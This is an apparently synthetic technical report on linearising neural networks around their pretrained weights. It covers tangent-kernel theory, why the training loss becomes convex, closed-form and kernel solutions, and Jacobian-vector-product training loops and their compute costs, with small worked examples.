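# Linearising Neural Networks Around Pretrained Weights: Convex Training and Its Cost in Accuracy

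## What does it mean to linearise a network around its pretrained weights?

A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of arithmetic operations, and the adjustable numbers in those operations are its weights. In an image classifier, the input is the pixels of a photograph and the output is a list of scores, one for each category. The network can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full list of weights. Only training changes the weights, so a trained network uses the same θ for every input.

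Training a network means finding weights that make a loss small, where the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. This is usually done by gradient descent, which computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Most practitioners start from a network already trained on a large general dataset, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and continue gradient descent on a smaller dataset for their own task. The first stage is called pretraining and the second fine-tuning. The weights at the end of pretraining are the pretrained point, θ0.

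Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Keeping the pretrained weights fixed and training only a new final layer takes much less compute. This layer, called a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, which are called features. Because the features are fixed, training the probe is an ordinary linear fit.

The linear probe is predictable but limited, because only the final layer can adapt. Full fine-tuning is usually more accurate but much harder to predict. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020) report in *LQF*, a paper on image classifiers, that small changes in the training data or training settings can lead to vastly different results, even when training starts from a pretrained network. Linearising aims for a compromise between the two methods. Every weight can change, but the output changes linearly with the weights, which makes the training problem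 convex for the usual losses.

### The first-order expansion

For a function g of one number, calculus supplies the tangent line: near a point t0, g(t0 + δ) is approximately g(t0) + g′(t0)δ. A network has many weights, so its tangent has one slope per weight. Write Δ = θ − θ0 for the displacement, the change in the weights from the pretrained point. Multiplying each weight's slope by that weight's change and adding everything to the original output gives the linearised model:

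f_lin(x) = f(x; θ0) + J(x)Δ

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ0. It has one row per output and one column per weight. Strictly, f_lin is affine in Δ because it has a constant term, f(x; θ0), but this report follows the literature in calling it linear.

The word applies to the weights only. Take a network with two weights, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, and let the pretrained point be a = b = 1. Its linearised model is

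f_lin(x) = (1 + Δa)·tanh(x) + Δb·x(1 − tanh²(x))

Doubling both displacements doubles the change in the output at every x. The output is still nonlinear in x, since with no displacement it is 0.76 at x = 1 and 0.96 at x = 2. Achille and colleagues note that a linearised deep network is still a "highly non-linear function of the input". It can separate categories that no straight line through pixel space could, because it adds up curves that come from the pretrained network. Training only sets how much of each curve to add. The example has two curves, tanh(x) and x(1 − tanh²(x)), one for each weight, so a network with tens of millions of weights has tens of millions of curves.

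The linear probe is a special case of linearisation. If b stays at 1 and only a changes, the formula reduces to (1 + Δa)·tanh(x), which is exactly what the real network computes. The same holds for networks of any size. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that a network in which only the final layer trains is identical to its linearisation. The linearisation becomes an approximation when lower layers change too.

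A new task often has its own categories and needs a new final layer, whose weights in θ0 must be chosen because pretraining didn't produce them. Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, first train a linear probe and then expand around the pretrained lower weights together with the probe's weights. Their linearised model is the probe plus a correction from the gradients of the upper layers. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), a mathematical study of small networks, instead resets the final layer so that the network outputs zero when fine-tuning begins. The choice matters because it determines f(x; θ0), the constant term to which all later corrections are added.

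The approximation's accuracy depends on how far the weights move from their pretrained values. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the error by a constant times the square of this distance. The constant is larger for networks whose Jacobian changes quickly as the weights move.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The simplest network that shows all of this is f(x) = a·b·x, with pretrained point θ0 = (1, 1). It is the one-dimensional case of a diagonal linear network, which *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) uses as a minimal model of fine-tuning: the predictor is a plain product of weights, and yet the loss is already non-convex in those weights. (The example happens to be linear in x as well, which real networks are not.)

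The derivative of a·b·x with respect to a is bx, and with respect to b it is ax. At (1, 1) both equal x, so the Jacobian is (x, x) and

f_lin(x) = (1 + Δa + Δb)x

The real network with the same weights computes (1 + Δa)(1 + Δb)x, which expands to (1 + Δa + Δb + ΔaΔb)x. Linearising drops only the term ΔaΔb·x.

Suppose the training data consist of one example, x = 1, for which the pretrained network outputs 1 and the correct answer is 1.2. The linearised model fits this example whenever Δa + Δb = 0.2. Many displacements satisfy this equation, and the smallest is (0.1, 0.1). Gradient descent finds this one when it starts from zero displacement, because the two slopes are equal and so the weights change by equal amounts. In their survey *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) give the general result that, with a squared loss and enough weights to fit the data, gradient descent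 in very small steps takes a linearised model to the exact fit nearest its starting point.

If the correct answer is now 3, the linearised model needs Δa + Δb = 2, and the smallest solution is (1, 1). In full fine-tuning of the real network, the two weights also stay equal throughout, but they stop when their product reaches 3, at a = b = √3, or about 1.73. The table shows both solutions and the output of each model at x = 1 under each displacement.

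| Target | How training chose Δ | Δ | Output of the linearised model | Output of the real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | on the linearised model | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.2 | 1.21 |
| 1.2 | on the real network | (0.095, 0.095) | 1.19 | 1.2 |
| 3 | on the linearised model | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | on the real network | (0.73, 0.73) | 2.46 | 3 |

For the near target it hardly matters which model one trains and which one uses. For the far target it matters a great deal.

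### Three uses of a linearised model

When someone reports the accuracy of "the linearised network", the term can refer to any of three procedures. The table shows how much their results can differ.

In linearised training, we choose Δ to minimise the loss of the linearised model, then predict with that same model. In the example, the linearised model fits both targets exactly. The real network is used only to compute f(x; θ0) and J(x).

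After-the-fact linearisation starts from full fine-tuning. One trains the real network and puts its final displacement Δ into the linearised model, which gives 2.46 where the fine-tuned network gives 3. If the outputs agree, the fine-tuning run stayed in the region where the tangent is accurate, which researchers call kernel behaviour. If they disagree, the run left that region, but one can't infer how well linearised training would have done, because fine-tuning optimised Δ for the real network, not the linearised one.

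*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) compared both procedures on the same networks and found this split. The study fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on pictures paired with text, on eight classification tasks that included car models, road signs and handwritten digits. After-the-fact linearisation scored well below the fine-tuned network at every model size. Training the linearised model directly gave scores very close to the fine-tuned network's in most cases. Judging by the after-the-fact scores alone would therefore underestimate how well a linear model can do these tasks.

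The remaining procedure is to train the linearised model and then load θ0 + Δ into the original architecture. The real network runs faster than the linearised model and existing software already supports it, but its output can miss the target. In the example, gradient descent from the pretrained point finds the displacement (1, 1), which gives 4 in the real network for a target of 3. The size of the overshoot depends on which of the many solutions training finds. The displacement (2, 0) fits the linearised model equally well and gives exactly 3 in the real network, because only one weight moves and the dropped term is zero.

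Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks*, trained a network to reproduce a smooth two-dimensional function. They then linearised it at its trained weights and solved for a weight displacement within a limited set of directions. The linearised model cut the squared error on test points from about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹². When they moved the real network's weights along the same displacement, the error fell slightly for very small steps and rose for larger ones.

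They also give a one-weight example in which a linearised model reaches a target that its network cannot. Let the output be q(θ) = (θ − 1)² + 2, which never falls below 2, and let the target be 1. At θ = 1.1 the output is 2.01 and the slope is 0.2, so the tangent line, which has no minimum, reaches 1 after a step of −5.05. At the resulting weight, θ = −3.95, the real function gives about 26.5.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, met the same problem in Bayesian deep learning, which replaces a single setting of the weights with a probability distribution over many. A standard shortcut for computing that distribution amounts to linearising the network. Weights drawn from the distribution predicted poorly in the original network, but matched or beat the ordinary trained network when used in the linearised model. Immer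 and colleagues conclude that inference and prediction should use the same model, which also applies directly to linearised training.

### From very wide random networks to pretrained ones

The idea began as theory about networks with random starting weights. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) studied fully connected networks in the limit where each layer becomes infinitely wide. They described training through the tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, which measures how strongly a training step on input x′ changes the output at x. In an ordinary network K changes as the weights move, but they proved that in the infinite-width limit it stays constant throughout training. Lee and colleagues then showed that a sufficiently wide network follows nearly the same path under gradient descent as its first-order expansion in the weights, with a gap that shrinks like one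 over the square root of the width. They also found close agreement in experiments with finite-width networks.

Widening the two-weight example shows why width has this effect. We can replace the single product a·b with a hundred products, each with its own pair of weights equal to 1 or −1. The output is their sum times x, divided by 10 (the square root of 100, the scaling that the theory uses). If 55 of the products are +1 and 45 are −1, the output at x = 1 is again 1. To reach a target of 3, linearised training moves each weight by only 0.1, because the change is spread over two hundred weights. Copying those weights into the real network gives 3.01, where the single pair gave 4. The tangent kernel at x = x′ = 1 rises from 2 to 2.06, compared with a rise from 2 to 8 for the single pair.

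Networks in practical use are not that wide, and in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) describe the expansion at ordinary widths as only a rough approximation. They note that in earlier work on standard image benchmarks, networks linearised at their random starting weights performed much worse than the networks themselves, but the gap shrank greatly when the expansion was done later in training. Expanding around pretrained weights is an extreme case of expanding late in training.

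Mu and colleagues linearised networks around their pretrained weights in 2020, and presented their work as the first attempt to apply neural tangent kernel theory to practical pretrained networks. They argued that the approximation can hold without infinite width for two reasons. A pretrained network is already close to a good solution for a related task, so its weights may not need to move far, and the structure in real data reduces the width required. Later that year, Achille and colleagues changed the loss, activation function and optimiser, which brought the accuracy of linearised image classifiers much closer to that of full fine-tuning.

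The expansion can hold because the network is wide or because its weights stay close to θ0, and a proof based on width does not automatically cover a pretrained network of ordinary size. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide network can be linearised around its pretrained weights. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) also relies on the expansion, but cites proofs for infinitely wide random networks and only experimental support for pretrained language models. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, instead keep the weights close to θ0 by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared distance from it. With this penalty, they derive a limit on how far the fine-tuned network can drift from its linearised counterpart.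 If the penalty is too strong, the weights cannot move far enough to learn the task.

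## Why does the training loss become convex, and when is it quadratic?

A network's weights determine its outputs, and the outputs determine the training loss. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph. But the outputs are a nonlinear function of the weights, and Jacot and colleagues note that this generally makes the loss highly non-convex in the weights. Linearising the network makes its outputs a linear function of the weights, which is enough to make the loss convex in the weights too.

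The network f(x) = a·b·x has a non-convex loss even with a single training example, x = 1 with target 3. Its squared error is (ab − 3)², which is zero at a = b = √3 and at a = b = −√3 but 9 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. A convex function can't rise between two of its lowest points. The origin is a saddle, where the slope is zero but the loss decreases in some directions and increases in others. Its curvature (the second derivative along a direction) is −6 along the line a = b and +6 along the line a = −b. Gradient descent with small steps from a = 1, b = −1 follows the line a = −b and converges to the origin, where the loss is 9.

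The linearised model around (1, 1) has squared error (Δa + Δb − 2)². Its curvature is 4 in the direction where Δa and Δb grow equally, and 0 in the direction where one grows and the other shrinks by the same amount. These curvatures are the same everywhere, so the surface is a straight trough with its floor along Δa + Δb = 2. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(Δa² + Δb²) raises both curvatures by λ, to 4 + λ and λ, and turns the trough into a bowl with a single lowest point.

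### The proof

Suppose there are n training examples, k outputs and m weights. Let f0 be the list of the pretrained network's nk outputs on all the examples, and let J be the nk × m matrix of stacked Jacobians. The linearised outputs on the training set are z = f0 + JΔ, and the loss is C(z) for some convex function C.

Take two displacements, Δ1 and Δ2, with outputs z1 and z2, and mix them as sΔ1 + (1 − s)Δ2, where s lies between 0 and 1. Because the outputs are linear in the displacement, the mixture's outputs are exactly sz1 + (1 − s)z2. The convexity of C then gives

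C(sz1 + (1 − s)z2) ≤ sC(z1) + (1 − s)C(z2)

The left side is the training loss at the mixed displacement, and the right side is the same mixture of the two original losses. The training loss is therefore convex in Δ. This holds even if Δ is large, the network is narrow or the expansion is a poor approximation. The argument fails for the real network because mixing weights does not mix outputs. In the example, a = b = √3 and a = b = −√3 both give an output of 3, but their midpoint gives 0.

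Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, write the curvature of a training loss as the sum of two terms. The first is JᵀHJ, where J is the network's Jacobian and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The second multiplies the network's second derivatives by the slope of the loss at the current outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, the first term can't be negative, so all negative curvature comes from the second. A linearised model's second derivatives are zero, so the second term vanishes. At the origin of the example the Jacobian is zero, so the saddle comes entirely from the second term.

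The linearised loss therefore differs from the second-order expansion of the real loss. At the pretrained point (1, 1), the linearised and real losses have the same value and slope, but in the direction where both weights increase equally, the real loss has curvature 0 and the linearised loss has curvature 4.

### Which losses give a quadratic problem

From here on, squared loss means ½‖f0 + JΔ − Y‖², where Y stacks the targets in the same order as f0. The factor ½ cancels the 2 from differentiating, and in the example it reduces the curvature from 4 to 2. With this loss, H is the identity matrix, so the curvature in the weights is JᵀJ. This matrix depends on the pretrained network and the training inputs but not on Δ, so the loss is quadratic in Δ.

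Classifiers more often use cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the k scores into probabilities p that add up to 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct category's probability. The matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the scores is diag(p) − ppᵀ. The curvature along any change in the scores is the variance of that change under p, which is never negative, so linearised training with cross-entropy is convex.

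Cross-entropy loss isn't quadratic in the scores, because its curvature changes with the predicted probabilities p. With two categories at 50% each, the larger of the two curvatures is 0.5, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. The other curvature, in the direction that adds the same number to both scores, is always zero because that change leaves the probabilities the same.

A loss that is not convex in the outputs stays non-convex after linearising. Plenk and colleagues give an example with a single output, which a softmax-like formula turns into a probability. The loss is the squared difference between that probability and a target of 0.5, plus a small penalty for moving away from the starting output of 5.5. The total has two minima, at outputs of about 0.98 and 5.24. It is lower at 5.24, where the predicted probability is above 99%.

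### The closed form

With squared loss and a penalty on the displacement, linearised training minimises

½‖f0 + JΔ − Y‖² + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so Jᵀ(f0 + JΔ − Y) + λΔ = 0. Collecting the terms in Δ gives

Δ* = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ(Y − f0)

The matrix to invert is m × m, Jᵀ is m × nk, and Y − f0 has nk entries, so Δ* has m entries, one per weight. The inverse exists for any λ > 0 because the curvature in every direction is at least λ, which also makes the minimum unique.

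Achille and colleagues omit the transpose on the second J in this formula, so the dimensions don't match, and they label the result as the weights when it is the displacement. Their loss also has no ½ on the squared error and multiplies the targets by a constant α, so its solution has λ/2 in place of λ and αY in place of Y.

In the example, J is the row (1, 1) and Y − f0 is 2, so both displacements equal 2/(2 + λ). With λ = 0.1, each is about 0.95 and the output is about 2.90, slightly below the target.

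### One unknown per example and output

A network with 25 million weights would need a matrix JᵀJ with 625 trillion entries. An equivalent formula avoids it. Both (JᵀJ + λI)Jᵀ and Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI) multiply out to JᵀJJᵀ + λJᵀ, so they are equal, and the inverse can move to the other side of Jᵀ:

Δ* = Jᵀα, where α = (K + λI)⁻¹(Y − f0) and K = JJᵀ

K is the tangent kernel evaluated on every pair of training examples and outputs. Lee and colleagues call it the empirical tangent kernel when it is computed from the weights of an actual finite-width network. The unknowns are now the nk entries of α. A task with 1,000 examples and 10 categories has 10,000 unknowns, and K has 100 million entries, which fit in a computer's memory. The advantage disappears on large datasets such as ImageNet, whose roughly 1.3 million training images and 1,000 categories would give over a billion unknowns, many more than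 the network has weights.

For a new input x the prediction is

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ0) + K(x, X)α

where X stands for all the training inputs. The model adds to the pretrained output a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples. Substituting the solution back shows that each weight in this sum is the training error that remains on that example and output, divided by λ. In the example with λ = 0.1, the remaining error is about 0.095 and α is about 0.95.

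The term f(x; θ0) matters when the pretrained network's outputs on the new task are nonzero. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues write linearised fine-tuning of language models in this kernel form but omit the term, which is correct only if the starting outputs are zero or the targets are measured relative to them. Low-rank methods can also reduce the size of K. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026), a paper on valuing individual training examples, describes a "pseudo tangent kernel" that uses one number for each pair of inputs instead of a k × k block, and reports that it remains effective at pretrained weights.

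With cross-entropy, the penalised minimum has no closed form, but Plenk and colleagues show that it solves a system of nk nonlinear equations. The prediction is again the starting output plus a weighted sum of similarities, where each weight is the target probability minus the predicted probability, divided by λ.

### What the model learns first

For squared loss the kernel also describes the whole course of training. Consider gradient descent in very small steps with learning rate η and no penalty. The weights change at the rate −ηJᵀ(f − Y), where f is the current list of linearised outputs. Multiplying by J gives the rate of change of the outputs, −ηK(f − Y). K is constant, so this equation has an exact solution:

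f_t = Y + exp(−ηKt)(f0 − Y)

In the example K is 2, the starting error is −2, and the output at time t is 3 − 2exp(−2ηt).

With several examples, exp(−ηKt) is a matrix. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of error across the training set that shrinks without changing shape. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ is multiplied by exp(−ηκt), so training removes the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

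For two similar training images, K might have 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. The eigenvalues are then 1.9, for the error the two images share, and 0.1, for the difference between their errors. When ηt reaches 2, about 2% of the shared error remains, compared with 82% of the difference. The model learns what the two images have in common 19 times as fast as it learns to tell them apart.

Jacot and colleagues used a very wide random network to compute the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits, which were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue was almost the same for every digit. When training has removed 99% of the error along this pattern, about 90% remains along the second. Jacot and colleagues argue that patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, which is a reason to stop training early.

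The penalty has a similar effect. At the penalised minimum, a fraction λ/(κ + λ) of the error along each pattern remains. For the two similar images with λ = 0.1, 5% of the shared error and 50% of the difference remain. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use the same relation to bound a linearised model's training error before training it, from the largest and smallest eigenvalues of its kernel.

### Which minimum gradient descent picks

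Without a penalty, the training loss of a linearised network has many minimisers if the network has more weights than training constraints. Fitting 1,000 examples with 10 outputs each imposes 10,000 equations, so a linearised network with 25 million weights has at least 24,990,000 independent directions in which the displacement can change without affecting any training output. Bartlett and colleagues state the general result for one output. If the n rows of J are linearly independent and the network has m weights, the displacements with zero loss form a flat space of dimension m − n.

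Gradient descent can't move along these flat directions, because each step is a combination of the rows of J and a flat direction is perpendicular to every row. Starting from Δ = 0, it can only reach a solution of the form Jᵀα. Any other solution differs from this one by a flat direction, and by Pythagoras's theorem the extra component makes it longer. Gradient descent therefore ends at Δ = JᵀK⁻¹(Y − f0), the exact fit nearest its starting point. The penalised solution approaches the same fit as λ shrinks to zero.

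The starting point and the optimiser both affect which minimiser training reaches. In the example, descent from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0) instead of (1, 1). If the optimiser takes steps twice as large for a as for b, descent from (0, 0) ends at (4/3, 2/3). All three displacements fit the training example, and in this small network they also give the same output on every other input. In a larger network, moving in a direction that leaves the training loss unchanged usually changes the output on other inputs, so different minimisers make different predictions.

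Cross-entropy without a penalty usually has no minimiser. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that when a linear model has many more weights than examples, some setting of the weights almost certainly classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up those weights then moves the loss closer to zero without ever reaching it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on such data keeps increasing the weights while their direction slowly converges to the one that separates the categories with the widest margin.

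A penalty restores a finite minimum. For one example with score z and the two-category loss log(1 + exp(−z)), training without a penalty increases z from zero without limit. Adding 0.005z² to the loss stops z at about 3.4, where the predicted probability is 97%. Label smoothing also restores a finite minimum, because it gives every category a small positive target probability, so infinite scores are no longer optimal.

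### What convexity does and does not guarantee

With a convex loss and a penalty, gradient descent with suitable step sizes reaches the same minimum from any starting point. Achille and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice by adding photographs of indoor scenes to a training set in stages, each time continuing from the previous weights. The linearised model stayed close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning restarted from scratch at every stage. Full fine-tuning that continued from its previous weights did substantially worse, which they attribute to poor local minima.

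The effects of changing the data can also be calculated. Under squared loss, Δ* is linear in the targets, so correcting ten labels at once changes the displacement by the sum of the ten separate changes. The closed form also implies that changing the targets by a vector δ moves the weights by at most ‖δ‖/(2√λ). Removing an example changes J as well, so the effects of separate removals don't simply add up, but a formula exists for that case too.

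Convex training can still be slow, because the largest curvature limits the step size and progress along the smallest curvature is then slow. In the example with λ = 0.01, the curvatures are 2.01 and 0.01, so the condition number is 201. Full fine-tuning can move to regions where the condition number is lower, but the linearised loss keeps its condition number from the pretrained point, which was above 1,000 in a network that Achille and colleagues measured. A run that stops after a fixed number of steps can therefore end far from the minimum, and its result depends on the learning rate and the optimiser.

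Convexity also doesn't ensure good accuracy on new data, because it concerns only the training loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, notes that only some of the solutions that fit a training set perfectly generalise well. Linear probes also have a convex training loss, but they are usually less accurate than fully fine-tuned networks. A linearised model's predictions on new inputs depend on the tangent kernel, and so on whether the pretrained network has similar gradients for inputs that are similar in the new task.

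## How is a linearised network trained without storing every gradient?

The closed-form solution and the gradient of the linearised loss both contain the Jacobian J, which has one row for each pair of training example and output, and one column for each weight. With 1,000 examples, 10 categories and 25 million weights, J has 250 billion entries and takes up a terabyte at four bytes per entry. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the Jacobian of a single photograph takes up 100 gigabytes.

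Gradient descent needs only two products involving J. The product J(x)Δ gives the model's output, and the product of Jᵀ with a list of output errors gives the gradient. A computer can calculate each product layer by layer without storing J, using about as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

### The Jacobian-vector product

The Jacobian-vector product J(x)Δ is the derivative of the network's output along a single direction in weight space. Suppose the weights move from θ0 to θ0 + rΔ, where r is one number. The rate at which the output changes at r = 0 is

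J(x)Δ = lim (r → 0) [f(x; θ0 + rΔ) − f(x; θ0)] / r

In the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x, with pretrained weights θ0 = (1, 1), weight change Δ = (0.1, 0.1) and input x = 1, the output at θ0 + rΔ is (1 + 0.1r)². Its derivative at r = 0 is 0.2. This derivative is the Jacobian-vector product, which has one entry per output, however many weights the network has.

Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes the derivative at r = 0 by applying the chain rule to each layer in turn. Alongside its ordinary value, each layer computes a tangent, which is the rate at which that value changes as r increases from zero. This is more accurate than estimating the derivative by running the network twice with a small r, which includes some of the network's curvature if r is too large and loses digits to rounding if r is too small.

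Mu and colleagues give the rules for convolutional networks. A linear layer, which includes convolutions, computes h = Wz + b from its input z. Writing ż for the tangent of the input and ḣ for the tangent of the output, the rule is

ḣ = ΔW·z + Δb + W·ż

The first two terms come from the change in this layer's own weights, and the third comes from changes in the layers below. The rule for ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, keeps the tangent where the input is positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs. It uses fixed statistics at the pretrained point, so Mu and colleagues merge it into the weights of the preceding convolution before training.

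In the example, the first layer multiplies x = 1 by a, giving an output with value 1 and tangent Δa·x = 0.1. The second layer multiplies that output by b, giving value 1 and tangent Δb·1 + b·0.1 = 0.2. Adding the final value and tangent gives the linearised prediction, 1.2. The real network gives 1.21, and the 0.01 difference is the ΔW·ż term that the rule omits.

A ReLU between the two layers changes nothing at x = 1, where its input is positive. At x = −1 the first layer has value −1 and tangent −0.1, and the ReLU turns both into zero. The prediction stays at zero for every displacement. In a linearised model, the pretrained weights alone determine which ReLUs are active for an input, whereas full fine-tuning can switch them on and off.

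### Rules for transformers

Transformers also need rules for attention, layer normalisation and the GELU activation function. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (Liu, Golatkar and Soatto, 2023) derives these rules and uses them to linearise an image classifier.

An attention layer combines information from different positions in the input, such as words or patches of an image. It multiplies the input at each position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. (This K is not the tangent kernel.) The scores S = QKᵀ/√d compare every query with every key, where d is the length of a key. A softmax turns each row of S into a row of P whose entries add up to 1, so each row of the output O = PV is a weighted average of the values.

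The linear-layer rule supplies the tangents of Q, K and V. The remaining tangents follow from the product rule and the derivative of the softmax:

Ṡ = (Q̇Kᵀ + QK̇ᵀ)/√d

Ṗ_ij = P_ij (Ṡ_ij − Σ_l P_il Ṡ_il)

Ȯ = ṖV + PV̇

By the middle line, a weight grows only if its score grows faster than the weighted average for its row. For example, if one query has two keys with equal scores and values 1 and 3, both weights are 0.5 and the output is 2. If the first score has tangent 0.2 and the second has tangent 0, the weights have tangents 0.05 and −0.05, and the output has tangent 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1. The linearised output is 1.9, and the real one is 1.9003.

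These formulas follow the appendix of *Channel Match* (2026), a paper on generating three-dimensional shapes. Liu and colleagues reach the same result row by row, without the √d scaling, but their printed matrix formula has some transposes in the wrong place.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers x and divides by its standard deviation σ to get x̂. It then multiplies by weights γ and adds weights β. Let c be the tangent of x minus its own mean. The tangent of the output is

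Δγ·x̂ + Δβ + (γ/σ)·(c − x̂·mean(x̂·c))

The last term is zero if the tangent only shifts or rescales the whole list, because normalisation removes such changes.

GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, computes x·CDF(x), where CDF is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its derivative is CDF(x) + x·PDF(x), where PDF is the density of the same distribution, and multiplying the incoming tangent by this derivative gives the outgoing tangent. Liu and colleagues print CDF(x) + x·CDF(x) instead, which appears to be a slip. The correct factor is 1.08 at x = 1 and 1.09 at x = 2, while the printed formula gives 1.68 and 2.93. Comparing hand-written rules with automatic differentiation would catch such errors.

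### The training loop

With these rules, linearised training looks much like ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Freeze the pretrained weights θ0 and set the displacement Δ to zero. If the task has new categories, choose the weights of the new final layer first, for example by training a linear probe.
2. Draw a batch of training examples.
3. Run a forward pass that computes values and tangents together, and add them at the output to get f_lin(x) = f(x; θ0) + J(x)Δ.
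4. Compute the loss from f_lin(x) and the targets, including any penalty on Δ.
5. Run a backward pass, which multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs by Jᵀ. This gives one gradient entry per weight. Add the gradient of the penalty.
6. Update Δ with the optimiser, leave θ0 unchanged, and return to step 2.

Suppose the target in the example is 3 and Δ is currently (0.1, 0.1). The prediction is 1.2, so with squared loss the slope at the output is −1.8. The backward pass multiplies this slope by the second layer's input, which is 1, to get the gradient for Δb, and by b and x, both 1, to get the gradient for Δa. Both gradients are −1.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, both displacements rise to 0.28 and the next prediction is 1.56.

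Full fine-tuning at the same displacement would multiply by the current weights, 1.1, instead of the pretrained ones. Its prediction would be 1.21 and its gradients would be −1.97.

The loop uses forward mode for the prediction and reverse mode for the gradient. The documentation of JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, explains the difference. One forward-mode pass gives J times one direction, so finding the gradient this way would take one pass for each of the 25 million weights. One reverse-mode pass gives the gradient of a single number, the loss, with respect to all the weights. Reverse mode uses more memory because it needs the intermediate results from the forward pass, which take more space in deeper networks. A forward-mode pass can discard each layer's results as it goes.

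### Compute and memory costs

Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication. An ordinary linear layer needs one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, according to *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026). A linearised layer needs three in the forward pass, to compute W·z, ΔW·z and W·ż. It still needs only two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of ΔW and one for the gradient passed to the layer below. No gradient has to be passed back through W·z, because it depends only on frozen weights.

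| | Forward pass | Backward pass | Total for one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Linearised training | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Linearised training with W·z already stored | 2 | 2 | 4 |

By this count, linearised training takes about 1.7 times as much computation as full fine-tuning, and prediction takes three times as much as with a fine-tuned network. Mu and colleagues estimate that linearised training needs twice as many linear operations as fine-tuning the same layers. Liu and colleagues write that prediction could take up to twice as much computation, but their own timings are closer to the count in the table. With one image at a time, a training step took 0.204 seconds, against 0.147 for the original transformer, and a prediction took 0.065 seconds, against 0.021.

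Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, reports a similar training overhead for a language model with about a billion weights. On one graphics processor, each run took about 3.5 hours with the linearised model and 2.5 hours with the ordinary one. To generate text, Erdogan loads θ0 + Δ into the original architecture. This avoids the extra computation of predicting with the linearised model, but the output can differ from that model's.

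Linearised training also stores θ0 and Δ separately, so it needs one extra copy of the trained weights. The increase is modest because full fine-tuning with Adam, a common optimiser, already stores the weights, their gradients and two running averages. For 25 million weights, the extra copy takes 100 megabytes.

Attention can require much more memory. Transformer software ordinarily uses FlashAttention, which computes attention in blocks and never stores the full table of scores, but the standard version doesn't return tangents. Plain attention code does, but it stores the whole table, whose size grows with the square of the input length. *Channel Match* describes a model with inputs of 30,000 positions, for which a single table has 900 million entries, and the plain version ran out of memory. Each row of Ȯ depends on four sums over the keys, so the paper uses a modified FlashAttention that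 accumulates these sums block by block.

That routine computes the tangent but doesn't backpropagate through it, which step 5 of the training loop requires. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) describes a version that does both, and reports that a Jacobian-vector product through attention takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass. Both routines were developed for other training methods, but the attention layer only needs the tangents of its queries, keys and values, so the same code would work for linearised training.

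### Linearising fewer layers and storing activations

The simplest way to reduce the memory and computation required is to linearise only the top layers and freeze the rest. The displacement in the frozen layers is then zero, so they have no tangents and need only an ordinary forward pass. The lowest linearised layer receives a zero tangent, which removes its W·ż term. Training remains convex because the output is still linear in the trainable weights.

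Mu and colleagues linearise only the last convolutional layer or the last block of layers, after finding that gradients from lower layers added little accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Liu and colleagues mostly linearise the last of their transformer's 24 equal-sized attention blocks, which holds less than 5% of the weights. If a linearised block takes three times as long to run as an ordinary one, linearising one block makes prediction take about 8% longer, and linearising all 24 triples the time.

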